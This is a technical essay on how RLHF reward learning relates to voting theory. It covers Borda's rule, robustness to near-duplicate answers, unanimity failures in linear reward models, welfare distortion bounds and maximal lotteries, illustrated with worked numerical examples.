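Defenders of Borda's rule say it finds answers many people can accept. In the 55/45 example, nobody ranks B last, while 45 annotators rank A last, so B looks like a reasonable compromise even though a small majority prefers A.

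The economist Eric Maskin (2024) defends Borda's rule in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* using an example with the same preferences. Suppose the 45 annotators who rank the answers BCA change their ranking to BAC. A then wins by 0.775 to 0.725, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's independence condition forbids this reversal, but Maskin considers it justified. The 45 probably see a large gap between B and A when they rank C between them, and a smaller one when they rank C last.

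The inference assumes that an observer has no reason in advance to expect one alternative's utility to behave differently from another's. Under that assumption, two alternatives are further apart in utility, on average, if a third lies between them. Maskin replaces independence with a weaker condition, which allows the group's ordering of two alternatives to depend also on how many others each person ranks between them. Borda's rule is the only voting rule that meets this condition and several mild ones, such as treating all voters equally.

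His assumption is less plausible for answers a language model generates. The number of answers between A and B then depends partly on what the model tends to write, and near-copies of one answer can fill the gap whether people's preference between A and B is strong or weak.

Critics object that rewarding broad acceptability favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Suppose half the annotators want a firm yes and half want a firm no. Both groups rank a hedged answer second, an irrelevant answer third and the opposing view last. The hedged answer has a Borda score of 0.67, against 0.5 for each firm answer, so training favours the hedged answer even though no annotator ranks it first.

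Whether that is a good result depends on how people feel about the hedged answer. They might find it nearly as good as their favourite, or useless but less annoying than the opposing view, and their comparisons would be identical in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the safer answer has much lower average utility. Answer *a* gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0. Answer *b* gives 90% of people 3 and the rest 1, while *c* gives everyone 2. A majority prefers *a* to each alternative, and its average utility is 6, against 2.8 for *b*. But *b* has the higher Borda score, 0.65 to 0.60, because 90% of people prefer it to *c*.

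Borda's rule can still pick a divisive answer over an inoffensive one if a large enough majority ranks it first. If 70 annotators rank three answers ABC and 30 rank them CBA, A scores 0.7 and B only 0.5. Training then favours A, which 30% of annotators rank last, over B, which nobody ranks last.

### What the theorem assumes

Real training differs from the theorem's conditions in several ways. Developers have only a limited sample of comparisons, and Dai and Fleisig point out that nothing guarantees which annotators judge which answers. If different kinds of people judge different pairs, the recorded shares don't describe any single population.

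The choice of pairs matters too. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies leaderboards that rank chatbots by Bradley–Terry scores, warns that the result may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. In the 55/45 example, if nobody compared A with C, the fitted scores would match the direct vote between A and B and put A first.

The theorem extends to pairs in which developers draw both answers independently from the same source, provided the Borda score weights each rival answer by how often it is drawn. But the winner can then depend on the source. B ranks above A only if C makes up more than 10% of the answers drawn.

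Finite best-fitting scores must also exist. Newman gives Zermelo's condition for this, that a chain of wins must lead from every competitor to every other. An answer that every annotator prefers to all its rivals breaks the condition because it never loses, so its score grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds another increasing term to $F$, so the scores still follow the Borda order. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that with such a penalty the average win rates determine the scores as well as their order.

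The least realistic condition is that each answer's score can be set independently. A reward model is a neural network that scores every answer to every prompt with the same weights, so changing one score affects others. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores closely followed Borda scores in a small synthetic test, where each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. A reward model whose scores are more constrained can order answers differently from Borda, and can even rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

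## Voting requirements that reward learning breaks

Arrow's independence condition is demanding, and defenders of Borda's rule such as Maskin argue for giving it up. Two weaker requirements are much harder to argue against. One is that adding a near-copy of an answer should barely affect the scores. The other is unanimity, which means that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. Reward learning can break the first because it follows Borda's rule, and the second because a reward model scores every answer with the same weights.

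### Near-copies of an answer

Voting theorists call candidates clones if no voter ranks another candidate between them. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding a clone of one candidate shouldn't help or hurt the others.

Borda's rule fails this test. Suppose we add an answer C to the 55/45 example, and every annotator ranks it just below B. B then overtakes A. C could be B with a clumsy sentence added, so someone could make the model answer B by adding slightly worse versions of B to the training data.

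Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ways of responding, so the same substantive answer appears in many near-copies that differ in wording, order or length. The number of near-copies in the training data depends on how developers sampled and filtered the answers, as well as on what people want. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to deal with.

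In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang adapt Tideman's requirement to reward models, using a measure of distance between answers. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\epsilon$ such that adding an answer within $\epsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing answer's score by more than $\delta$, and the scores of the two similar answers differ by at most $\delta$.

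They prove that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, with a penalty on large scores, isn't robust in this sense. Their setting is easier for the method than the 55/45 example, because they assume that choices are noisy and that each annotator values similar answers similarly, so votes between near-copies split almost evenly.

Adding a copy of an existing option can still change the winner. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, 50% prefer X to Z, and 65% prefer Y to Z. X has the highest Borda score, with 0.55 to Y's 0.525. If we add a copy of Z that annotators can't tell from the original, Y's score rises to 0.567 and X's falls to 0.533, so training favours Y. This happens because Y does better than X against Z, and that comparison now counts twice.

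### Weighting answers by how distinctive they are

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each answer a weight. First, the developer represents each answer as a point in a space, for instance with an embedding model, which converts texts to lists of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. Next comes the weight $w(y)$, which is the share of the whole space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other answer in the set. The weights add up to 1, and answers in a crowded region have to share it. The last step multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both answers:

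$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y\neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,p(y,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

The second sum is the penalty on large scores, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Their illustration uses a square with sides of length 1 and answers at three of its corners. The answers at (0,0) and (1,1) each have a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1,0) has 0.25. They add a near-copy of the answer at (1,1) at (0.9,1). The copy gets a weight of 0.395, and the original's weight drops to 0.025. Together the two have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the weights of the answers at (0,0) and (1,0) fall slightly to 0.34 and 0.24. These changes shrink as the copy moves closer to the original.

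Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones. The fitted scores still rank answers by a form of Borda's rule, a weighted average win rate in which a win over a distinctive answer counts for more than a win over one of many near-copies. If Z and its copy split the weight that Z had alone, X stays first.

The proof relies on near-copies splitting the vote, so it doesn't cover the 55/45 example. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, B still wins, with a weighted win rate of 0.6 to A's 0.525. People can strongly prefer one of two answers with similar embeddings when annotators reliably punish a small flaw in the other.

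The guarantee therefore depends on how the developer measures similarity. An embedding might put "this drug is safe" close to "this drug is not safe". An odd answer in an otherwise empty region gets a large weight even if the model would almost never give it, because the weights measure volume. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of specifying when answers count as close. Sharing weight is also simple only when two items either are duplicates or aren't, and similarity is a matter of degree. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) therefore applies a cut-off distance and combines the results over a range of cut-offs. Changing the voting rule may not solve the problem either, since near-copies can affect even maximal lotteries, which ignore exact copies.

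Procaccia and colleagues tried their method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard loss, adding near-copies to the data changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art. Under the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The experiment shows that the failure can happen with real text, but Procaccia and colleagues chose the near-copies and simulated the annotators, and they say the experiment doesn't indicate how common near-copies are in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, whereas in practice each generated answer may appear in only one comparison.

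### Ranking an answer below one that everyone likes less

If each answer's score could vary freely, training would respect unanimity. Anyone who prefers $y$ to $z$ gives $y$ more Borda points than $z$, so if everyone prefers $y$, it gets the higher score.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can disappear when answers share parameters. They studied a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, as Dai and Fleisig's model does. Training adjusts only the weights. Developers can build such a model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model and training only the new layer. Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights, so the model can express each person's preferences exactly.

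Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many others. The loss must be either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rejected answer's reward rises relative to the chosen answer's. It must also be lower for some rewards than when the two answers' rewards are equal. For any such loss, there are answers and annotators for which the fitted reward ranks one answer below another that every annotator likes less.

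A small example shows how. Suppose the model has two features, helpfulness and safety. Two-thirds of annotators care only about helpfulness and one-third only about safety, and they compare every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 80 | 0.82 |
| Q | 90 | 90 | 0.59 |
| R | 11 | 93 | −0.01 |
| S | 10 | 92 | 0 |

Everyone prefers R to S because R is both more helpful and safer. But minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives a score that rises by 0.0070 for each point of helpfulness and falls by 0.0156 for each point of safety, so R scores lower than S.

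Nobody in this example dislikes safety. The negative weight comes from the other five pairs, on which annotators split two to one. The loss on each of those pairs is smallest when the scores differ by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however much the answers differ. With a weight on helpfulness alone, the best fit comes close to that difference for the four pairs that are about 80 or 90 points apart. But P is only 10 points more helpful than Q, so its score is less than 0.1 higher. P is also 10 points less safe, so a negative weight on safety increases its lead to 0.23. This puts R and S in the wrong order, but they are so similar that their term in the loss rises by less than 0.01.

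The gap between R and S is tiny, but the same weights apply to answers that no annotator has seen. An answer with 60 for helpfulness and 70 for safety would score 0.09 less than one with 50 and 60. The problem can't arise with only three answers whose features don't lie on a line, because a linear model can give them any scores.

Ge and colleagues' own proof uses six answers, in three pairs of near-copies. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in that proof, but it can be corrected and the theorem still holds.

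Reward learning also violates pairwise majority consistency in this example. Pairwise majority consistency requires training to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the reward model can produce it. Here that ranking is PQRS, which a reward model based only on helpfulness would produce.

Replacing the annotators' votes with the majority's choice on each pair restores this second property, but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the majority's choices can guarantee unanimity with a linear reward. Sometimes a linear model can't produce the majority's ranking, so the rule has to reverse some pair. The rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, and for any ranking it returns, there is a possible set of annotators with the same majority preferences who unanimously disagree with part of that ranking.

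### More flexible models and better data

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy show that the failure persists in some more flexible reward models. It occurs for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree $d$, even with two features and three annotators. It also occurs for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

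The proof first fixes the size of the model and then constructs a set of answers on which that model fails. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ answers, so degree 100 takes 10,102 carefully placed answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a large model will fail on a given dataset, and a model flexible enough to score each answer independently would respect unanimity.

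*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives a different reason for caution about richer features. Coarse features force the model to give the same score to answers that people can tell apart. Finer features remove this error but expose more majority cycles, which no single score can fit. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But adding features can't make the best possible fit worse, because a model doesn't have to use them, so the extra error must come from how the models were fitted.

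Hollender and Kraiczy also analyse the data, describing each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss always respects unanimity, even for answers outside the dataset. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary. The example above is far from meeting these conditions, since four of its six comparisons are long and point mostly towards helpfulness. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

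### A voting rule for linear rewards

Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule gives each answer a Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats by majority vote. First place goes to the highest-scoring answer that a linear reward can rank first while respecting every unanimous preference. The rule then fills second place the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continues down the list.

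The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if a majority of annotators do, and moving the winning answer up someone's ranking never makes it lose first place. The rule does not satisfy separability, which requires that if it gives the same ranking for two groups of annotators, it also gives that ranking for the groups combined.

Computers can efficiently check whether a linear reward can produce a given partial ranking by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 2,000 answers could require about two million. The rule doesn't require complete rankings, but it does require the majority preference for each pair and whether that preference is unanimous, neither of which can be determined from one label per pair. Nasipuri and colleagues add that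 if annotators' preferences aren't linear in the features, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, in which case the rule returns nothing.

Another drawback is that the majority decides everything that isn't unanimous. In the example, the rule returns PQRS whether 51% or 99% of annotators care only about helpfulness. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable in such cases, because a tiny change in the split can reverse the result, and a compromise between the groups may be better. The rule also determines only a ranking, but the later stage of training depends on the gaps between scores, and many different gaps fit the same ranking.

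### How often unanimity fails in real data

The theorems describe worst cases, so their practical importance depends on how often ordinary data resembles those cases. Nasipuri and colleagues measured this using 2,710 small elections from a study of AI-assisted deliberation. In each election, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 elections and fitted a linear reward to 768 features of each statement. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the reward reversed the order of 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.7% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed.

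Nasipuri and colleagues also fitted a linear reward by a method that directly penalises reversed majorities. That reward reversed only 0.4% of the unanimous pairs and 1.7% of the others, so the features weren't the main obstacle. During fitting, the method adjusts each statement's score individually, keeping the adjustments as small as possible, and then discards them. Both sets of figures describe the pairs used in fitting, so they don't show how either reward would rank new statements. They also don't cover reward models in which training adjusts the features as well.

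Agreement among five people is also limited evidence of unanimity in the wider population. If 80% of a population prefers one statement to another, five randomly chosen people will all prefer it about a third of the time, so some of the reversed pairs probably weren't unanimous in the wider population. Unanimity would be rare among hundreds of annotators. It is more common when the "voters" are a few written principles that developers use to judge answers, the case Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind. A violation could then give an answer a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

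## Strength of preference and the welfare lost without it

Developers who want a model to do the most good for its users need to weigh strong preferences against weak ones, which is hard to do from comparisons alone. The usual measure of that good is welfare, the average of everyone's utilities.

### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for this measure in 1955. It relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method of measuring utility from choices between gambles. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, we can set A's utility at 1 and C's at 0. If they are indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B's utility is 0.7. These utilities measure the relative sizes of one person's preferences, but their zero point and unit are arbitrary.

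The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states Harsanyi's theorem with three conditions. The first two are that each person's ranking of lotteries and the overall ranking follow expected utility theory. The third is a form of unanimity, which requires that a lottery at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. If all three conditions hold, the overall ranking orders lotteries by the sum of people's expected utilities, given a suitable unit for each person.

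By the third condition, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on individual expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each person's expected utility and must also average the overall value, which is possible only if overall value is a weighted sum of those utilities.

In his second argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer who has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in society. An observer who follows expected utility theory will choose whatever gives the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that the observer would give priority to the worst off.

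The economist Peter Diamond objected to one of the conditions, that the overall ranking follow expected utility theory. If two people need the same medicine equally, it is equally good overall for either to get it. By that theory, a coin toss between them is then no better than giving it to one of them, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi's utilities had no independent quantity to misrepresent.

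### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone still has to decide how large one person's unit of utility is compared with another's, a comparison Arrow considered meaningless. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, pointed out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In his account, a person's utility depends on their circumstances and psychological traits, and the same psychological laws apply to everyone. We know those laws poorly and will sometimes misjudge people, especially those from other cultures, but a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. He conceded that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as how much enjoyment people really get from very esoteric abstract art.

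Harsanyi also distinguished between comparing differences in utility and comparing levels. Adding utilities requires knowing whether one person would gain more than another would lose, but not which of them is better off. Rawls's rule of favouring the worst-off requires only comparing levels.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparisons of utility between people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He uses an older idea from Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive.

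Research on language models often sets the unit of utility by applying the Bradley–Terry model to each annotator separately, which treats the consistency of an annotator's choices as a measure of how strong their preference is. A careful annotator with a mild preference and a careless one with a strong preference can make the same choices, and the model then assigns them the same difference in utility.

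### Why comparisons don't reveal the sum

Even with an agreed unit, pooled comparisons don't determine which answer has the higher average utility. Let $d_i$ be the amount by which person $i$ prefers the first answer to the second, negative if they prefer the second. Developers want to know the average of $d_i$, but they observe the average of $\sigma(d_i)$.

In one population, everyone is indifferent between the two answers and picks each half the time. In another, a third of people prefer the first answer by 2.197 units of utility and pick it 90% of the time. The other two-thirds prefer the second answer by 0.847 units and pick the first only 30% of the time. The first answer's win rate is 50% in both populations, but in the second population its average utility is about 0.17 units higher than the second answer's.

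The strong preference is 2.6 times the size of the weak one, but it moves the choice probability only twice as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens. Swapping the two answers in the second population leaves the win rate at 50% but makes the other answer the better one. Collecting more comparisons from new annotators would not distinguish these populations, however many were collected. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises for any curve that isn't a straight line.

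### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare a rule delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the rule could deliver as little as half of what was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out this ratio for the main training methods. They consider a single prompt and unlimited data, and assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1. An annotator with utilities $u$ prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability

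$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(z))\big)$$

The parameter $\eta$ describes how reliably people choose in line with their utilities, and is unrelated to the penalty weight $1/\beta$. If annotators would pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.60.

If each annotator makes only one comparison and there are many answers, the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee is

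$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The formula measures how much the logistic curve bends, and it equals about 2.34 when $\eta$ is 4.60. At that value, a very weak preference moves the choice probability about 2.34 times as far per unit of utility as the strongest possible preference does.

The proof uses a population in which a minority has a strong preference. Suppose $\eta$ is 4.60, about 19% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, and the remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the annotators evenly, although A's average utility is 0.19 and every other answer's is 0.08. The data don't show which answer is A, so a rule can only guess. The ratio approaches 2.34 as the majority's preference and the minority's share shrink together.

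Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the formula above. The square appears because their proof compares the Borda winner with the best answer indirectly, through how each does against an average rival, so the bend in the curve enters the bound twice. The true distortion may be lower, but for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, twice the best that any rule can guarantee.

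| Chance of picking the worst possible answer over the best | $\eta$ | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees get worse as annotators become more reliable, because inconsistent choices are evidence of how strong a preference is. An annotator who almost always picks the answer they prefer produces nearly the same labels whether the gap in utility is moderate or huge. Older work on distortion assumes that voters never make mistakes, and under that assumption Borda's distortion is infinite.

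These ratios are worst cases, and they also depend on where the utility scale's zero is set. Raising everyone's utility for every answer by the same amount would change nobody's choices but would bring every ratio closer to 1.

### What the drift penalty adds

Gölz and colleagues model the penalty as a limit on how far the policy may move, and compare the trained policy with the best one within that limit. In this setting, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

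An example with three answers and $\eta$ at 4.60 shows how this happens. For 95% of people, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0. For the other 5%, B is worth 1 and both A and C are worth 0. The average utilities are 0.95 for C, 0.19 for A and 0.05 for B. Against C, A wins 4.8% of comparisons and B wins 5.9%, because B's few supporters strongly prefer it. If C appears 40 times as often as A or B in the comparison data, comparisons with C dominate the fit and B gets a higher score than A, even though A wins 68% of their direct comparisons.

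This does no harm if the model can answer C. But suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and C so rarely that making C even slightly common would exceed the limit. Training then moves the model from A to B, and average utility ends up near 0.05 when 0.19 was possible.

The welfare loss can be unbounded if developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to do at least as well as any rival policy in head-to-head comparisons, instead of training it to earn a high score. This method keeps the best possible guarantee in all these cases.

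The three-answer example depends on a mismatch, since C dominates the comparisons but the starting model hardly ever produces it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. The paper studies a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to $\eta$ times a bound on the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the compared answers come from the starting model itself, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. The risk in practice is therefore greatest for developers who reuse comparisons of answers from other models. This paper is much more favourable to RLHF than the earlier one, which Nika Haghtalab also co-wrote.

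### Asking for more than one comparison

Gölz and colleagues' lower bound assumes one comparison per annotator. With several comparisons per annotator, a rule could take into account which labels came from the same person. But ordinary voting rules don't do this, and the same bound still applies to any rule that doesn't favour an answer that loses every majority contest. In the 19% example, A could narrowly lose every contest and still be the best answer.

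If developers asked each person the same question twice, they could see that people disagree in the population split between a third and two-thirds. Annotators there repeat their choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% in the population where everyone is indifferent. Developers still couldn't see which side feels more strongly, because annotators repeat the first answer as often as the second. Asking a third time would show that, since annotators in the split population pick the first answer all three times in 26% of cases and the second in 23%.

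People remember what they said, so in practice the questions have to differ. Halpern and colleagues describe two recent results, by Keertana Chidambaram and co-authors and by Luise Ge and co-authors, for populations whose utilities are linear in known features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population and the proportion of each. Developers could then optimise any welfare formula.

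Another option is to show annotators three answers and ask which is best. Suppose half the annotators rank the answers ABC and half rank them CBA. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. Asking for the best of three distinguishes these two populations, because nobody in the first would pick B and a third of people in the second would. According to Halpern and colleagues, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and co-authors show that such questions can identify a population's utilities almost completely, again under structural conditions.

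Response times are easier to collect, since software can record them without asking people extra questions. A quick choice suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests a close call. But long answers take longer to read, so developers would have to separate reading time from hesitation.

### Nash welfare and the worst-off group

Average utility does not reflect how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first answer because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

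One comparison per annotator doesn't provide enough information to make this choice. Half the people prefer each answer, so the win rate is 50%, the same as if everyone were indifferent and the answers tied on Nash welfare. Pooled win rates therefore can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, which fairness-based objectives require.

Nash welfare doesn't require a common unit of utility, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every answer and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it requires a meaningful zero for each person.

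A stricter objective is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a version of this objective. As Gölz and colleagues describe this line of work, developers sort annotators into clusters by their preferences, fit a reward model for each cluster, and train the policy to maximise the lowest reward among them. A minority's preferences are then scored separately instead of being pooled with everyone else's.

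Harsanyi's point about levels applies here. Suppose one group scores two answers at 1 and 3, and a second group scores them at 2 and 0. The first answer is better for the worse-off group because its lowest score is 1, while the second answer's is 0. Adding 3 to both of the second group's scores fits that group's comparisons equally well, but the lowest scores become 1 and 3, so the second answer wins. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group, and that choice can change which answer wins.

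### Whose feedback counts and who loses

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set the zero at what a person would get if the model chose between two answers by tossing a coin. They assume that utilities are linear in known features. A model's effects on everyone then reduce to one list of numbers, its impact $\psi$. If $\theta_n$ is the list of weights that person $n$ puts on the features, that person's welfare is

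$$U_n = \langle \theta_n, \psi \rangle, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\langle \alpha_z, \theta\rangle) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]$$

where $z$ is a choice between two answers, $\alpha_z$ is the difference between their features, and $\theta$ is the model's own weights. A negative $U_n$ means that person $n$ would be better off with the coin.

If the questions in training match those the model later faces, RLHF provably has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. An annotator who supplies 10% of the labels on every question therefore has 10% of the influence. Strong feelings increase that influence only by making the annotator's labels more consistent.

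This can lower average welfare when a minority has much more at stake. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 10, and that all of them always choose their favourite. The model answers A 80% of the time. Compared with the coin, each supporter of A gains 0.3 and each supporter of B loses 3, so average welfare falls by 0.36. A more decisive model makes these gains and losses larger. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that scaling up a model's weights helps people whose preferences agree with the model's across the questions it faces and harms those whose preferences oppose them.

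One study estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, describing each answer by 15 features, and calculated how each person would fare under different rules. Some of them would be worse off under RLHF than under a coin toss. The same was true of the policy with the highest total welfare, because large gains for some people can outweigh losses for others in the total.

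Their remedy is to maximise total welfare subject to a floor below which nobody may fall. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of welfare in which the people at the floor get extra weight. Raising the floor as high as possible gives the worst-off person the most protection. In the chatbot data, higher floors reduced average welfare, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

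These welfare figures come from preferences fitted to each person's choices, so they are measured in the Bradley–Terry model's unit, and their accuracy depends on how well the 15 features capture what people care about. In separate data on kidney allocation and food donations, people differed more in how strongly they felt than in what they wanted, and the extreme conflicts that produce the worst-case results did not occur.

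## Lotteries and sets of models in place of one score

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it always ranks the answers, even when the people who supplied the comparisons have no consistent ranking as a group. One alternative is to train a language model towards a lottery over answers. Another is to keep several reward models that disagree with each other roughly as often as people do.

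### Cycles that no score can represent

Suppose 100 annotators rank three answers: 35 rank them ABC, 25 BCA, 20 CAB and 20 CBA. A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 65 to 35. A score that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which no three numbers satisfy, so a larger neural network wouldn't help.

Bradley–Terry fitting still returns scores. The Borda scores are 0.45 for A and 0.525 for both B and C, so B and C tie even though 60% of annotators prefer B to C. In a finite sample, one of the two will score slightly higher by chance, and strong optimisation can then make the model choose that option nearly every time.

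Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of answers is tied, a score that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and any scores that decrease down the ranking agree with every majority. Training may still fail to find such scores. The earlier example with 55 and 45 annotators has no cycle, but Bradley–Terry fitting put the majority's favourite second.

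How common cycles are depends on what one assumes about how people rank the answers. With three answers, if every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings is equally likely, about 6% of populations have a cycle. With $n$ answers and at least three annotators who each rank them at random, Liu and colleagues show that the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches one quickly as $n$ grows. They extend this result to the Luce model, in which answer $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$ and an annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The extension requires the weights to stay within fixed limits.

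They conclude that reward-based training will fail to represent human preferences, but the Luce result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In that model, a random annotator prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores $\log\lambda$. One score therefore fits the wider population perfectly. The cycles arise because a fixed panel of annotators is a small sample for a growing number of answers, many of them nearly tied. The theorem doesn't establish how often large groups of people have a cycle with wide margins, like the one above.

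### The maximal lottery as a game

Imagine two players who each secretly name an answer. The first player's payoff is the majority margin: the share of annotators who prefer the first player's answer minus the share who prefer the second player's. The second player's payoff is the negative of that, which makes this a zero-sum game. In the example, the first player's payoffs are:

| First player names | Second names A | Second names B | Second names C |
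|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

A player who always names the same answer loses to an opponent who knows it, as in rock-paper-scissors. Randomising avoids this. If $M(y,z)$ is the margin of $y$ over $z$, a maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ that solves

$$\max_p \min_q \sum_{y,z} p(y)\,M(y,z)\,q(z)$$

where $q$ is the opponent's lottery. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee more than zero, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that some lottery guarantees exactly zero.

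To find it here, call the probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, and require the first player to break even whichever answer the second player names:

$$-0.1b + 0.3c = 0, \qquad 0.1a - 0.2c = 0, \qquad -0.3a + 0.2b = 0$$

The first equation gives $b = 3c$ and the second gives $a = 2c$, and these also satisfy the third. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery is 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

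The lottery's probabilities depend on the margins by which answers beat each other in head-to-head majority votes, not on how many people like each answer best. C gets only 1/6 even though it is the favourite of 40 annotators. B is the favourite of 25 but gets 1/2, because it loses only one contest, and by a narrow margin.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. If there isn't, Liu and colleagues show that the lottery uses only answers from the smallest group whose members all beat every answer outside it. The lottery may leave out some answers in this group. In one of their examples, four answers form a cycle, and the lottery gives three of them a probability of 1/3 each and the fourth zero.

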